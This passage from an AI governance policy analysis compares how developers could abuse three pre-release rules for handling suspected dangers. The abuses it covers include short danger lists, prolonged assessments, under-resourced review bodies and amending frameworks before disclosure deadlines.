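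Supporters of firm commitments would choose the holding rule and keep the hold in place if the body missed its deadline. They could combine it with a short list of actions excluded without review.

### How a developer could abuse each rule

The proceeding rule is the easiest to abuse. A developer can keep its list short, or leave a danger in a category for further research, without breaking its commitments. It also benefits from not investigating possible dangers, because it is unlikely to list one it hasn't confirmed.

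Under the assessment rule, a developer can keep studying a danger for as long as the product is profitable, or decide that the rule does not cover it. The EU Code, for instance, covers only risks that are specific to the most advanced abilities, significantly affect the EU market and can spread at scale. A company could argue that a new risk fails one of these tests and never assess how likely it is. A fixed end date for each assessment would prevent developers from prolonging it, and letting an outsider decide what the rule covers would make it harder for them to wrongly exclude a risk.

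The holding rule gives a developer reasons to appoint lenient members to the body, tell them little, or give them too few staff to decide in time. If the hold lapses at the deadline, the developer benefits from every delay. If it continues, the body can block a product by doing nothing, and a rival or a disgruntled employee could raise weak alarms to slow the company. Too many alarms would also make the reviews worse. If overworked reviewers missed four dangers in five, p would have to be above 15%, instead of 3.75%, for holding to be better than releasing in the first example.

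A developer can also escape any of the three rules by amending its framework during the interval. In California it would have to publish a material change and the reasons for it within 30 days, but the model could already be on sale by then.
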